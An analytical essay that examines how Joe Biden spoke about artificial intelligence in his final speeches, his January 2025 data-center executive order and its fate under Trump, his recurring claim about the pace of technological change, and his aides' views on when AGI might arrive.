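In that speech, Biden reviewed four years of foreign policy, and for most of it he mentioned AI only in lists of American strengths. According to the White House transcript, he said his administration had increased the country's power by "taking the lead on artificial intelligence", and that American technologies, including AI, were "the envy of the world". Near the end, he urged the next administration to carry forward "two issues that have been central to my presidency", AI and clean energy.

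Calling AI central was generous. Khalid (2025) observed in *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* that Ukraine, Gaza, China and the withdrawal from Afghanistan had overshadowed both AI and climate.

He then spoke about AI for four sentences, about 75 words. He said the United States was ahead in AI, "must stay in the lead" and must not offshore the technology "as we once did with computer chips and other critical technologies". He said AI could reshape "economies, governments, national security, entire societies", so the United States and its closest allies had to lead in protecting people's rights, safety and data.

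The third sentence implies that Biden expected AI to matter in nearly every part of life, since software that only wrote advertisements or helped hackers would not reshape governments and entire societies. But he described only AI's effects, as he had at the United Nations, and didn't say what it would be able to do or when. He then turned immediately to rights, safety and data, his usual concerns since 2023. He also stumbled over the word "reshape", so he was probably reading.

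Biden then gave clean energy about 120 words and made much the same argument for it. He said that China was trying to dominate the industry and "capture the market of the future", and that the United States had to win. He was far more alarmed about climate change itself, which he called "the single greatest existential threat to humanity", and he said that people in the incoming administration who doubted it were "dead wrong". He did not describe AI as a threat in this State Department speech, although less than four months earlier he had told the United Nations that there might be no greater test than AI. Ranking climate change above AI would be strange for someone who expected AGI within a few years and feared it, but less strange for someone who expected AGI soon and thought it would go well.

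### The comparison with chips

Khalid's article quotes Biden warning against offshoring AI "as he once did with computer chips", which sounds like an attack on Trump. The official transcript has "we" instead of "he", which makes more sense because American companies moved chip production abroad over decades, under presidents of both parties.

Biden reminded the diplomats that Americans invented the chip. But companies gradually found it cheaper to have chips made in Asia, and the United States came to depend on factories there for parts for its cars, phones and weapons. By January 2025, the Biden administration was spending more than $30 billion to subsidize chipmaking at home, The Express Tribune reported.

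The AI equivalent of a chip factory is a data center, a building full of computers that train and run the models. A company might put one abroad because electricity is cheaper there or permits come faster. If enough companies did so, Americans could come to rely on other countries for AI as they had for chips. The United States still led in AI, and Biden was asking his successor to keep that lead.

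The comparison to the chip industry suggests that Biden saw AI as a vital industry. It doesn't suggest that he expected machines to do most mental work, since chips are vital for other reasons. It also implies that a country can recover from falling behind, since his government was paying to bring chip production back. People who expect AGI soon often fear that whoever gets it first will gain a permanent advantage. Biden may have shared that fear, but the chip industry would be a poor example of it.

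His speechwriters may have included the line to prepare listeners for an executive order he signed the next day. In the White House press release on the order, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership* (2025), his staff called AI "too important to be offshored".

### January 14: "out-built"

The order came with a written statement in Biden's name. In its best-known line, he promised that America would not be "out-built" in the technology that "will define the future". In the second half of the same sentence, in the White House text, he refused to sacrifice environmental standards. He mentioned "profound implications for national security" without saying what they were, and gave curing disease and limiting the effects of climate change as examples of what AI could do. He also promised to speed up the building of AI infrastructure and to set aside some computing capacity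 for small businesses and startups.

The order itself, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies for AI data centers. The press release describes the data centers as "gigawatt-scale". A gigawatt is about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The order defines a "frontier AI data center" as one that could train a model about as good as the best of its time, or better.

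The timetable was tight for projects of that size:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | The two departments each pick at least three possible sites |
| March 15, 2025 | The Interior Department finds land for clean power plants |
| March 31, 2025 | The two departments invite companies to bid |
| June 30, 2025 | They announce the winners |
| End of 2025 | Agencies finish issuing construction permits |
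| January 1, 2026 | Companies start building |
| December 31, 2027 | The centers run at full capacity |

The last three dates were goals rather than deadlines. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy research group, called the timeline "clear, if ambitious". Every date fell after Biden left office, so meeting them would be up to Trump.

The order also had many conditions for the companies:

- **Power.** A company had to secure enough new clean electricity to match its data center's use hour by hour. Nuclear power counted as clean, and so did gas plants that captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.
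- **Cost.** The company would pay for everything, including new power lines, the government's environmental reviews and rent at the market rate.
- **Security.** It had to guard its buildings and model weights, disclose its investors and cooperate with the government's AI Safety Institute in studying the dangers of its models. It also had to offer those models to the government for national security work, in line with a memorandum that Biden had signed in October 2024.
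- **Labor.** In choosing winners, the departments would consider whether bidders planned to pay prevailing wages, hire apprentices and sign agreements with construction unions. They would also look for a plan to deal with the risks that AI itself posed to workers.
- **Chips.** The company had to buy an "appropriate share" of its most advanced chips from American factories, or have a plan to start using them.

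The last condition connects the order to Biden's policy on chips. He had subsidized chip factories, and now he wanted AI companies to buy from them. The government had paid chip companies to build in America, but it would charge AI companies rent.

### What Trump kept

Trump liked the idea of using federal land. *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (Shivaram, 2025) quotes him telling reporters in his first week back in office, "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers." That same week he revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

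President Trump's Energy Department announced 16 possible data center sites on April 3, 2025, in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*. Biden's order had called for bids by then, but the department only asked companies for information. The department kept Biden's goals for the end of 2025 and the end of 2027 in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands*.

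On July 23, 2025, Trump replaced Biden's order with his own, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). He continued to offer federal land but dropped the requirement for clean power, and gas turbines and coal plants are among the equipment his order supports. He also went further than Biden in offering public money. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) mentions loans, grants and tax incentives.

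The next day his administration picked four sites, Marshall (2025), in *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land*, reported. They were in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and three of them had made very different progress by the summer of 2026:

- **Savannah River, South Carolina.** In July the government chose a company to negotiate a lease for a data center with two gigawatts of its own power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).
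- **Paducah, Kentucky.** A $100 billion campus is to go up at a former uranium plant, as Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reported. The government expects it to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The headline of ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) also calls it a "gas complex", which is hardly what Biden had in mind.
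- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee.** The Energy Department was not accepting the proposals it had asked companies for, and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio, Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August.

Under Biden's timetable, companies would have started building that January. At Savannah River they were still discussing the lease more than six months later.

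### Why the hurry?

Biden may have wanted the data centers by the end of 2027 because he expected very powerful AI at about that time. The order offers some support for this, since it calls for keeping "powerful future systems" away from America's adversaries, protecting model weights and researching the models' dangers. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, told reporters that by around 2028 the leading companies would want data centers of up to five gigawatts for training, according to PBS. But Chhabra was forecasting the size of the data centers, and both his forecast and the order may reflect higher expectations of AI than Biden had.

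In Biden's own speech, the words about reshaping governments and entire societies best fit this explanation. The phrase about technology that will "define the future" also fits, if he wrote or cared about the statement issued in his name. Neither passage describes a broad capability or gives a date for one. The 2027 date comes from the order and applies to the construction work.

The other explanation is that this was ordinary industrial policy, and more of Biden's words fit it. He talked about offshoring, compared AI to chips and paired it with clean energy as a contest with China. "Out-built" applies to factories and bridges as much as to AI. A government with no interest in AGI would also have had reasons to move fast. An Energy Department study had estimated that data centers might use up to 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2028, according to S&P Global's *Biden executive order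 seeks to boost AI data centers* (2025), and power lines take years to plan and build. Biden also had six days left in office, which is enough to explain the timing of the order.

The conditions make the industrial explanation more convincing. Biden asked companies to find new clean power, consider union agreements and buy American chips, all of which could slow them down. A president sure that AGI would arrive by 2028, and that the first country to build it would dominate the others, would probably have let companies burn whatever fuel they could get. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) counted a dozen mentions of "clean power" in the order and noted how well the order matched Biden's other climate policies.

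This argument has limits, because Biden thought climate change was an existential threat and might have accepted some delay in AI to avoid making it worse. The conditions could also be a compromise among advisers who wanted different things. Trump's support for using federal land is weak evidence for the industrial explanation, since the idea appealed to a president with very different views on AI safety.

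Both explanations could be true. An aide who expected AGI by 2028 could have chosen the dates in the order, and Biden could have signed it because he didn't want AI to move overseas as chip manufacturing had.

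## The farewell address of January 2025

The day after he signed the data center order, Biden gave his fifth and last formal address from the Oval Office. He began at 8 p.m. (Biden, *Farewell Address to the Nation*, 2025) and spoke for about 15 minutes. He listed some of his achievements but spent much of the speech on warnings, the best known about a "tech-industrial complex".

Biden brought up AI in the address only after he had finished explaining what worried him about the "tech-industrial complex," so he may not have meant AI companies by the term. The Daily Beast's *Joe Biden Torches Trump’s Tech Bros Oligarchy in Farewell Address* nevertheless counted the abuse of AI among the consequences of the complex.

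### How Biden got to AI

Biden's *‘I Want to Warn the Country’* (2025), the full text of the address, starts with that day's ceasefire deal in Gaza, the Statue of Liberty and his record. He first warned that a few "ultrawealthy people" held a dangerous amount of power and that an "oligarchy" was taking shape in America. He said Americans had stood up to the robber barons, the industrialists who built huge monopolies in the 19th century, when they "busted the trusts" and made the wealthy follow the same rules as everyone else. He wanted them to do it again.

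Biden then turned to climate change and said "powerful forces" wanted to undo his climate policies for their own profit. Next, he praised American technology and said he saw "the same dangers in the concentration of technology, power and wealth".

Biden cited Dwight Eisenhower, who warned of a "military-industrial complex" in his 1961 farewell address, and said he was "equally concerned" about a tech-industrial complex. He didn't define the term, but his examples were all about information: misinformation burying Americans, newspapers losing their editors, and social media companies giving up on fact-checking. He called for holding "the social platforms accountable".

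He turned to AI only after this, saying, "Meanwhile, artificial intelligence is the most consequential technology of our time". CBS News' *In final address, Biden warns of rise of "tech industrial complex"* kept the "meanwhile" and reported AI as a further point. Alabama Public Radio's *After half a century in politics, Biden bids farewell* (2025) did the same, covering misinformation first and AI separately.

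The Daily Beast's version has some basis. A "concentration of technology" could include AI, and right after the AI passage Biden called on Americans to confront "these powerful forces". The men he seemed to have in mind also had large stakes in companies that were building AI. Elon Musk had spent more than $250 million on the election, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams (2025). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had given money to Trump's inaugural committee and visited his club in Florida (Miller, Megerian and Long, 2025, *Biden uses farewell address to warn an ultra-wealthy ‘oligarchy’*). But Biden didn't say that AI would make such men more powerful, and the AI passage doesn't mention companies or wealth.

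### The AI passage, line by line

Biden spent about 130 words, or roughly a minute, on AI. The passage has none of the stumbles or asides that sometimes show when he is departing from a script, so he probably delivered it much as his staff wrote it.

Biden began by calling AI the most consequential technology of our time, "perhaps of all time". At the October 2023 signing, he had compared it only with other changes in his own lifetime. Electricity and writing had changed far more than AI had by January 2025, so the claim makes sense only as a prediction, and expecting AGI would be a good reason to make it. This sentence probably fits the short-timeline view better than any other in the speech. But he said "perhaps", and a technology can become the most important in history over five years or over a century.

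Next he said that nothing offered "more profound possibilities and risks" for the economy, security, society and humanity than AI. Two days earlier, he had called climate change the single greatest threat to humanity. The statements conflict if he meant that nothing poses a more profound risk to humanity than AI. He may have meant that nothing else combined so much hope and so much danger, or perhaps nobody had compared the two speeches. Superlatives like these are not reliable evidence of how he ranked the world's dangers.

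Biden gave one example of a benefit, saying that AI "even" had the potential to help end cancer as we know it. The word "even" suggests that he considered this close to the most AI could do. Ending cancer was also a personal cause for him, because his son Beau had died of brain cancer.

Without safeguards, Biden said, AI could endanger "our rights, our way of life", privacy, "how we work" and "how we protect our nation". Three of these are very close to his line at the United Nations four months earlier about ways of life, work and war, so a speechwriter may have reused it. He had moved from saying AI would change these things to saying it could threaten them, but he was less specific than in September, leaving out the deepfakes and engineered diseases he had named then.

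In setting that condition, Biden assumed safeguards would deal with the threats if somebody put them in place. That is reasonable for privacy, where a law can limit what companies collect. But many people who worry about losing control of AGI think nobody yet knows how to build the safeguards it would need.

Biden then said that AI must be "safe and trustworthy and good for all humankind". The words "safe and trustworthy" echo the title of his 2023 executive order, which he didn't mention.

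Biden went on to say that in "the age of A.I." it was more important than ever "that the people must govern". He didn't say what they must govern. He more likely meant voters rather than billionaires, since the speech was about oligarchy, he had quoted "We the People" from the Constitution a few minutes earlier, and his next subject was political reform. He could also have meant people rather than machines. In 2023 he had told the United Nations that people had to govern the technology instead of letting it govern them.

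Finally, he said that America, "not China", must lead the world in developing AI. This is in slight tension with his main warning, because the country could hardly lead without the big technology companies.

### What he left out

Biden didn't mention AGI or machines escaping human control, and he gave no dates for anything AI might do. He told Americans to hurry only on climate, saying, "There is no time to waste."

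He didn't propose anything specific for AI either. His list of reforms came straight after the AI passage:

- higher taxes on billionaires
- an end to hidden money in political campaigns
- 18-year terms and stronger ethics rules for the Supreme Court
- a ban on stock trading by members of Congress
- a constitutional amendment saying that presidents are not immune from prosecution for crimes they commit in office

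All of these proposals are about wealth and power in Washington. A law requiring safety tests for the largest AI models would have fit on the list, and by then it was clear that Biden's executive order might not last.

Biden's silence about AGI is more significant here than in most of his speeches, because he had no election to lose and no other government to win over. He was also willing to alarm people. The Associated Press' *Progressives are frustrated by Biden’s final-days warning of billionaire influence* (2025) noted that until that week he had never used the word "oligarchy" about American politics. A president who expected AGI during his successor's term would have had a strong reason to include it among his parting warnings, though Biden may have thought a short farewell was the wrong place to explain AGI to people who had never heard of it.

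### Eisenhower's two warnings

Eisenhower told Americans that new threats were always arising and that he would mention only two. People mostly remember the first, which concerned the military and the arms industry. According to the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said the country had no armaments industry before the Second World War but now had a permanent one, with three and a half million people working in defense. He thought this was necessary, but he feared that the armed forces and the arms makers together would gain "unwarranted influence" over the government.

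Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex" had two partners, a government customer and the industry that sold to it. Biden adapted the phrase to warn of a "tech-industrial complex", but he named only the technology side. He may have meant the incoming Trump administration as the other partner.

Eisenhower's second warning was about research. He said that teams in laboratories had overshadowed the solitary inventor, and that "for every old blackboard there are now hundreds of new electronic computers". Research had become so expensive that scholars depended on federal contracts, and he worried that federal money would come to dominate them. He also warned of an opposite danger, that public policy "could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

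The first warning fits the politics of AI in 2025 quite well. China had replaced the Soviet Union as the rival that made the industry seem indispensable, and the industry would gain influence as the government came to need it more.

But the second fits AI itself better. Biden had asked the heads of the leading AI companies to "educate us", and his executive order relied on them to report the results of their own safety tests. Officials who can't judge a technology have to trust the people who make it. If AI did overtake human thinking and planning, as some of the scientists Biden met had feared, the problem would get worse, because even the makers might be unable to check the AI's advice.

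One half of Eisenhower's second warning did not fit AI by 2025. He expected the government to control research by paying for it, but private companies were paying for the most advanced AI.

Biden quoted only the first warning. The second, an attack on a scientific elite, might have sounded wrong from a president who had asked Americans to trust scientists about COVID and the climate. But it came only a few paragraphs later in the same speech, and it would have been the better quotation if he or his speechwriters had been thinking mainly about AI. This is another reason to think that "tech-industrial complex" referred to rich men and social media.

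### The land offer of the day before

One objection to the address is that Biden had helped the people he was warning about. He had invited their companies to the White House, praised their voluntary promises, appeared at a Microsoft project in Wisconsin and, one day before the address, offered AI companies federal land. In *AI on public lands and Biden's environmental legacy*, published by High Country News, Jonathan Thompson wrote that the biggest winners from the land offer would be "the Musks, Zuckerbergs, Bezoses and Altmans of the world".

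Thompson also gave the main reply, that Biden attached conditions, and credited Biden for insisting on clean power. He thought the timing showed that Biden was sincere, since a president with a week left in office had no more political support to gain. But Thompson called the land offer a dangerous precedent, because Trump's administration would decide who got to build and wouldn't care how clean the power was. Trump later dropped the clean power requirement.

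Biden's antitrust officials had pursued major lawsuits against Google, Apple and Amazon, according to *After Biden’s “Tech-Industrial Complex” Warning, Trump Has an Opportunity* (2025), a commentary from ITIF, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology.

Eisenhower is open to a similar charge. The editor's introduction to his *Farewell Address (1961)*, on a history teaching site, says critics can fault him for overlooking how his own nuclear weapons policy had nurtured the military-industrial complex. But he had also slowed the push for more defense spending, according to the National Archives. Each president thought an industry was necessary but getting too strong. Those views are consistent, though each man would have been more convincing if he had expressed them earlier in his term.

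The objection does more damage to Biden's warning about oligarchy than to his remarks on AI, in which he asked for America to lead.

### Critics and defenders

Most of the published reaction was about billionaires, and some of the sharpest critics were on Biden's own side. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, wrote "Now he tells us" and said he had pressed for such a speech for four years. Marianne Williamson, who had run against Biden in the primaries, asked, "This is news?" Nina Turner, a co-chair of Bernie Sanders' last presidential campaign, told the Associated Press that it was "cowardly" to raise the threat with days left in office.

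Others accused him of hypocrisy. Common Dreams reported that David Moore of the investigative site Sludge recalled Biden accepting help in 2019 from a political fund led by private equity fundraisers. Scott Bessent, Trump's billionaire nominee for treasury secretary, pointed out that Biden had just given the country's highest civilian honor to two men who might count as oligarchs, the Democratic donor George Soros and the fashion designer Ralph Lauren. Jeff Hauser, head of the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, spoke of "whiplash" at seeing Biden condemn some billionaires while trying to please others. His group has since started tracking Biden officials' ties to AI companies.

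*Biden's Farewell F-You to Elon Musk*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that Biden considered Musk and Zuckerberg oligarchs because they no longer did what he told them. The article was referring to his administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19.

Sanders defended Biden, telling him he was "absolutely right" and calling oligarchy "the defining issue of our time". Adam Green, of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, predicted that people would feel the effects of the warning for years, as they had with Eisenhower's. Andrew Bates, a White House spokesman, said the speech was in line with four years of policies for working Americans. In an ABC News report carried by Good Morning America (2025), historians and economists said the problem had been building for a long time.

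None of these critics or defenders seems to have said much about the AI passage. This is some evidence that listeners at the time did not hear it as a warning that machines might soon outthink people, since someone in Congress would probably have commented on such a warning.

### "Existential"

Biden said that AI offered both possibilities and risks for the economy, security, society and humanity. In its comment on the passage, ITIF wrongly said he had characterized AI as an "existential threat" to them. It left out the possibilities and added the word "existential."

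Biden did use the word that evening, but for climate change. He had done the same in at least three earlier speeches that also mentioned AI:

| Date | What he called existential | What he said about AI in the same speech |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2023 | Climate change | Some scientists were very worried that it could overtake human thinking |
| September 19, 2023 | Climate change | It had "enormous potential and enormous peril" |
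| January 13, 2025 | Climate change | It could reshape economies, governments and entire societies |
| January 15, 2025 | Climate change | It was the most consequential technology, "perhaps of all time" |

Biden's January 13 line was the strongest, and *Biden slams Trump team in farewell warning on climate* (Bravender, 2025) led with it. Two days later, as wildfires burned in Los Angeles, Biden said the climate threat had "never been clearer".

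Biden doesn't appear to have applied the word to AI in any of his ten main statements on the subject, though he may have done so at a fundraiser or in private.

Biden also used "existential" for threats other than climate change. ABC News' *Five things to know about Biden's farewell address* mentions that he had called Trump an existential threat to the nation. Since he didn't use the word only for things that might kill everyone, his not applying it to AI suggests that AI was not among the two or three dangers he talked about with the most alarm, but tells us little about whether he thought AI could kill everyone.

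### After the White House

Biden has said very little in public about AI since he left office, at least in remarks that drew attention. He came closest to the subject on July 2, 2025, at a human resources conference in San Diego. SHRM, the professional association that held the conference, called this a "rare appearance" and said he was there to discuss topics including the future of work. He told the audience they were at the forefront of "tremendous change", which was creating opportunities but "also threatening jobs and entire industries".

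He probably had AI at least partly in mind, since in July 2023 he had said that it could "disrupt jobs and industries", though "disrupt" is a milder word than "threatening". But he doesn't name AI in the quoted remarks, and he went on to tell the audience that people were "the most important asset that we have". SHRM's news report on the session is mostly about family, empathy and leadership and includes nothing from him on AI. It does mention that he was working on a memoir of his presidency, a natural place to explain what his advisers had told him about AI and whether he believed them.

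In October 2025, Biden warned of "dark days" in a speech about attacks on free speech and Trump's use of executive power (Gomez Licon, 2025, *Biden warns of 'dark days' and urges Americans to stay optimistic*).

In September 2026, Barack Obama warned that AI could be "dangerous" without proper management and urged Democrats to develop policies for it, according to Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026). Biden doesn't seem to have made a similar appeal, even though AI had become far more capable by then and he had called AI central to his presidency.

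## The claim that coming change would exceed the last 50 years

From at least April 2021 to September 2024, Biden told audiences that the next 10 years, or perhaps fewer in later versions, would bring more technological change than the last 50. This was the only one of his regular lines about AI that gave a timeframe for future change, so if he had a timeline for AI in mind, this line is the most likely to reflect it.

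| Date | Coming period | How he qualified it | What he connected it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7, 2021 | 10 years | Something he tells young people | Very fast aircraft |
| April 28, 2021 | 10 years | "some of you know more about this than I do" | AI "and so much more" |
| April 14, 2022 | 10 years | Not at all | Science and technology in general |
| June 20, 2023 | 10 years | "and maybe even beyond that" | AI, which was "already driving that change" |
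| July 21, 2023 | 10 years, "or even in the next few years" | "an astounding revelation to me" | AI transforming people's lives |
| October 30, 2023 | "10, maybe the next 5 years" | "that's a fact" | AI accelerating the change |
| September 24, 2024 | "2 to 10 years" | "I argue" | AI changing life, work and war |

He also used the line at other events, sometimes with different figures. In an undated Grabien video clip titled *Biden*, he compares the next 10 years with the last 40.

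### An old line for students

Biden appears to have first made the claim as president in *Remarks by President Biden on the American Jobs Plan*, a speech about infrastructure on April 7, 2021. He said it was what he told the young people who worked for him and students when he visited colleges, so he had probably been making the claim before he became president.

His example that day was air travel, and he didn't mention AI. He imagined supersonic airliners and then a craft that could cross the world in about an hour at 21,000 miles per hour, faster than the International Space Station orbits.

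Biden added AI to the claim three weeks later, in his first speech to Congress. Biden (2021), in *Address to Joint Session of Congress*, said there would be more technological change in the next 10 years than in the last 50, and that this was "how rapidly artificial intelligence and so much more is changing". He made the claim as part of a request for money, saying that the country had once spent 2 percent of its gross domestic product on research and development but now spent less than 1 percent, and that China and others were "closing in fast". He listed batteries, biotechnology, computer chips and clean energy as technologies he wanted America to dominate, but not AI, although he had mentioned it a few sentences earlier.

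The line was probably in Biden's prepared remarks. Nextgov's *Biden Again Pitches Expanded Federal Research Investments to Keep U.S. Competitive* (2021) quoted it without his aside about people who knew more than he did, as a reporter working from those remarks would have.

A year later he used the line to argue for another research bill. In *Remarks at North Carolina Agricultural and Technical State University in Greensboro* (2022), he said he had already made the comparison that day while visiting the university's cybersecurity unit. He explained that science and technology were moving "so incredibly rapidly".

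Biden (2013) made a similar claim as vice president. In *A Chance to Write a New Chapter*, a speech at the University of Pennsylvania, he promised graduates "an era of breathtaking change and progress" and more rapid change than any generation in history had seen. He predicted self-driving cars, instant speech translation, much faster computers and crops that need no soil or water, and said he had the list from the White House's science advisers. A decade later, he told his own science council that its meetings had been among his favorites since the Obama years.

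In *The digital revolution could destroy the middle class, warns Joe Biden*, Biden (2016) also noted at the World Economic Forum that some experts thought recent advances were impressive but "mostly inconsequential to the overall economy". Still, Biden (2017) warned graduates at Colby College in Maine that so much would change within 15 years that even an astrophysicist would need retraining.

### What the early date rules out

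OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, almost 20 months after the infrastructure speech. The comparison therefore can't have begun as a response to the briefings on frontier AI that Biden received in 2023. He already believed it, or at least was already saying it, in the infrastructure speech, where his example was a fast plane.

In July 2023, according to the White House transcript, Biden called the prediction "an astounding revelation to me", which is puzzling because he had been making it for more than two years. He may have been exaggerating, or the revelation may have been the part he had just added, "or even in the next few years".

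The timing gives the second reading some support. On June 20, at the start of a private meeting with eight AI experts, Biden was still saying 10 years. A month later, in his next main statement on AI, he gave the shorter period. Perhaps someone in San Francisco or on his staff had told him that 10 years was too long. But he had also met AI scientists and company heads before June 20, and he hadn't changed the number after those meetings.

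The shorter periods could also have come from another of his stock lines. In *Remarks by President Biden at a Democratic National Committee Finance Event* (February 2023), he said that "the next three or four years" would determine what the country looked like for the next four or five decades. He was talking about world politics, not AI. Both lines pair a few years with about 50, so a speaker who uses both could easily mix them up.

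Biden used these figures close together that autumn. At a fundraiser in Minneapolis a few days after the October signing, Biden (2023) said that the next "two, three, four years" would shape the next four or five decades. In the next sentence, he predicted more change "in the next 10 years". If a briefing had persuaded him that five years was the better figure, he kept to it for less than a week.

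Biden's description of AI's role changed more steadily than his numbers did. In 2021 he cited AI as one of many examples of fast change. By June 2023 he said it was driving the change, and at the signing that October he said it was speeding the change up "at warp speed", according to the Biden administration transcript. What he saw and heard after ChatGPT came out probably caused this shift.

### The arithmetic

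If the next *T* years bring more change than the last 50 years did, the average pace of change in those *T* years must be more than 50/*T* times the average pace of the last 50 years.

| Coming period | Average pace, compared with the last 50 years |
|---|---|
| 10 years | More than 5 times as fast |
| 5 years | More than 10 times as fast |
| 2 years | More than 25 times as fast |

So Biden's boldest version was at least five times as bold as his original one. For comparison, when he led the government's cancer program, Biden (2016) aimed in *Weekly Address* to "do in five years what would otherwise take ten". That goal, which he treated as ambitious, would only have doubled the pace in a single field.

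These multiples are large because they compare the future with an average that includes the slow early years. Suppose the amount of change doubles every decade. If the 1970s brought 1 unit, the next four decades brought 2, 4, 8 and 16, for a total of 31 over all five. The decade after that would bring 32. The next 10 years would then bring more change than the last 50, as Biden said, although the pace would be only twice that of the decade before.

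The same reasoning applies to the shorter periods. Anything that has been doubling every five years will change more in the next five years than in the last 50, and anything that has been doubling every two years will change more in the next two than in the last 50. Moore's law, which Biden mentioned at Colby, is the observation that the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles about every two years. Measured in transistors, even his two-year version of the claim would be true for as long as that law held, and it would also have been true in 1990.

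If change has instead been coming at a steady rate, the claim is far more radical, because the pace would have to jump fivefold almost at once, or 25-fold for the two-year version. Biden never said what he was counting as change, so he could have been predicting either an upheaval or the continuation of a trend.

### Counting change

ITIF's *Biden Prediction of More Technological Progress in the Next 10 Years* (2023) is a rare attempt to check the claim. It lists one innovation for every year from 1973 to 2023 and concludes that 10 years could not possibly produce so many. But a list with one entry per year will show a constant pace whatever happened, because a year with 20 breakthroughs gets the same entry count as a year with none.

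The entries also show how hard it is to choose a unit for measuring change. DVDs are listed under 1995 and DVD players under 1997. Mobile phones appear about six times, from the first call in 1973 to a folding smartphone in 2018. The World Wide Web counts as much as a system for paying with the palm of your hand. The entries for 2021, 2022 and 2023 are all AI systems, which, if anything, supports Biden's case that AI was becoming the main source of change.

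ITIF has two better arguments. One is that inventions spread slowly. Motorola's Martin Cooper made the first cellphone call in 1973, phones went on sale about a decade later, and it took until 2016 for more American adults to live in homes with cellphones than with landlines. The other is that innovation gets harder, because earlier inventors made the easier discoveries and today's products are more complicated. Researchers have understood the principles of quantum computing for decades but have struggled to build useful machines.

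Someone who expected AGI soon could reply to the second argument that a very large number of AI researchers might make up for harder problems. The first argument would be more difficult for them to answer, because even if a machine could invent a new phone network in an afternoon, people would still have to put up the towers.

ITIF also worried that the prediction would make politicians complacent about supporting innovation. But Biden had used it in 2021 and 2022 to argue for more research money, telling Congress that change was coming fast and that America would fall behind without the funding.

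Biden also varied his description of what would increase. He usually said "technological change", but in Greensboro he left out "technological", and in the undated clip he said "change for the better". ABC News' *President Biden promises country will see more advancement in next 10 years* (2021) paraphrased it as "advancement", and ITIF as "progress". These terms differ in meaning, since deepfakes are a technological change that few people would call an advancement.

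### Why it is not a forecast of AGI

Biden's claim fits the short-timeline view. Human researchers could hardly speed up all of technology 25-fold in two years, but AI that could do their work might. If Biden had given this in 2024 as his reason for expecting so much change so soon, he would have been forecasting something very close to AGI.

Biden named no AI capability when he compared the coming change with the last 50 years, so the comparison is not a prediction of AGI. It would come true if AI remained a useful assistant while batteries, gene therapy and spaceflight all advanced quickly. It could also prove false in a world with AGI, if regulators, factories and customers took decades to make use of it.

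The periods are also odd for a forecast, because the time left before a particular event should shrink as the years pass. Ten years from April 2021 is April 2031, but in September 2024 Biden was still allowing up to 10 years, which moved the latest date more than three years back, to 2034. He had lowered the minimum to two years, but the range of "2 to 10 years" committed him to little more than he had said in 2021, because he would still be right if the change took the full 10.

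Biden may have had a view on AGI even though his range widened. A person who had always expected fast change, and then heard from people he trusted that it might come much faster, could reasonably keep the old number and put a smaller one in front of it. His tone fits this fairly well. In October 2023 he called the prediction "a fact", but when he lowered the near end to two years, he said "I argue". The shorter periods may therefore reflect short timelines he had heard about from others, though the evidence is weak because he never told the public what would happen in those two years.

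### December 2026

The two years ended in September 2026. By that December, more than a billion people were using AI, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis djbinder posted on the web forum LessWrong that month, makes a comparison much like Biden's. It counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025, which makes the recent pace over 60 times as fast. Others can check this figure because it covers one field and counts solved problems between stated dates.

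All this is what one would expect if Biden was right, but it can't show that he was. There is no common measure for advances as different as a proof about prime numbers and a new cancer drug, so they can't be totaled and compared with everything invented since 1974. The range he gave also doesn't end until 2034. And progress has been very uneven. Airliners, his first example, still fly at about the speed they did 50 years ago.

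## What his aides believed about timing and what they said of him

Biden never said in public when he thought AI might match people at most mental work, but two officials who shaped his AI policy have shared their own expectations. Ben Buchanan thinks AI powerful enough to transform society will probably arrive by 2030, and Jake Sullivan thinks it might.

### Ben Buchanan

Buchanan joined the White House in 2021 and later became its special adviser on AI. In March 2025, about six weeks after Biden left office, he was the guest on columnist Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. The episode's title, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", came from the show, not from Buchanan, who no longer spoke for any government.

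In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, a critical essay on the episode, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Buchanan defined AGI as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". That is a slightly stricter standard than being able to do most mental work, so anyone who expects AI to meet it soon must expect AI that can do most mental work at least as soon.

Buchanan doesn't seem to have been very attached to the term "AGI". In one passage he spoke of what would follow from "getting to A.G.I. or transformative A.I." Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* also used the second term in summarizing his view that transformative AI is likely before the end of the decade. The phrase usually means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI might still be bad at some things that people find easy.

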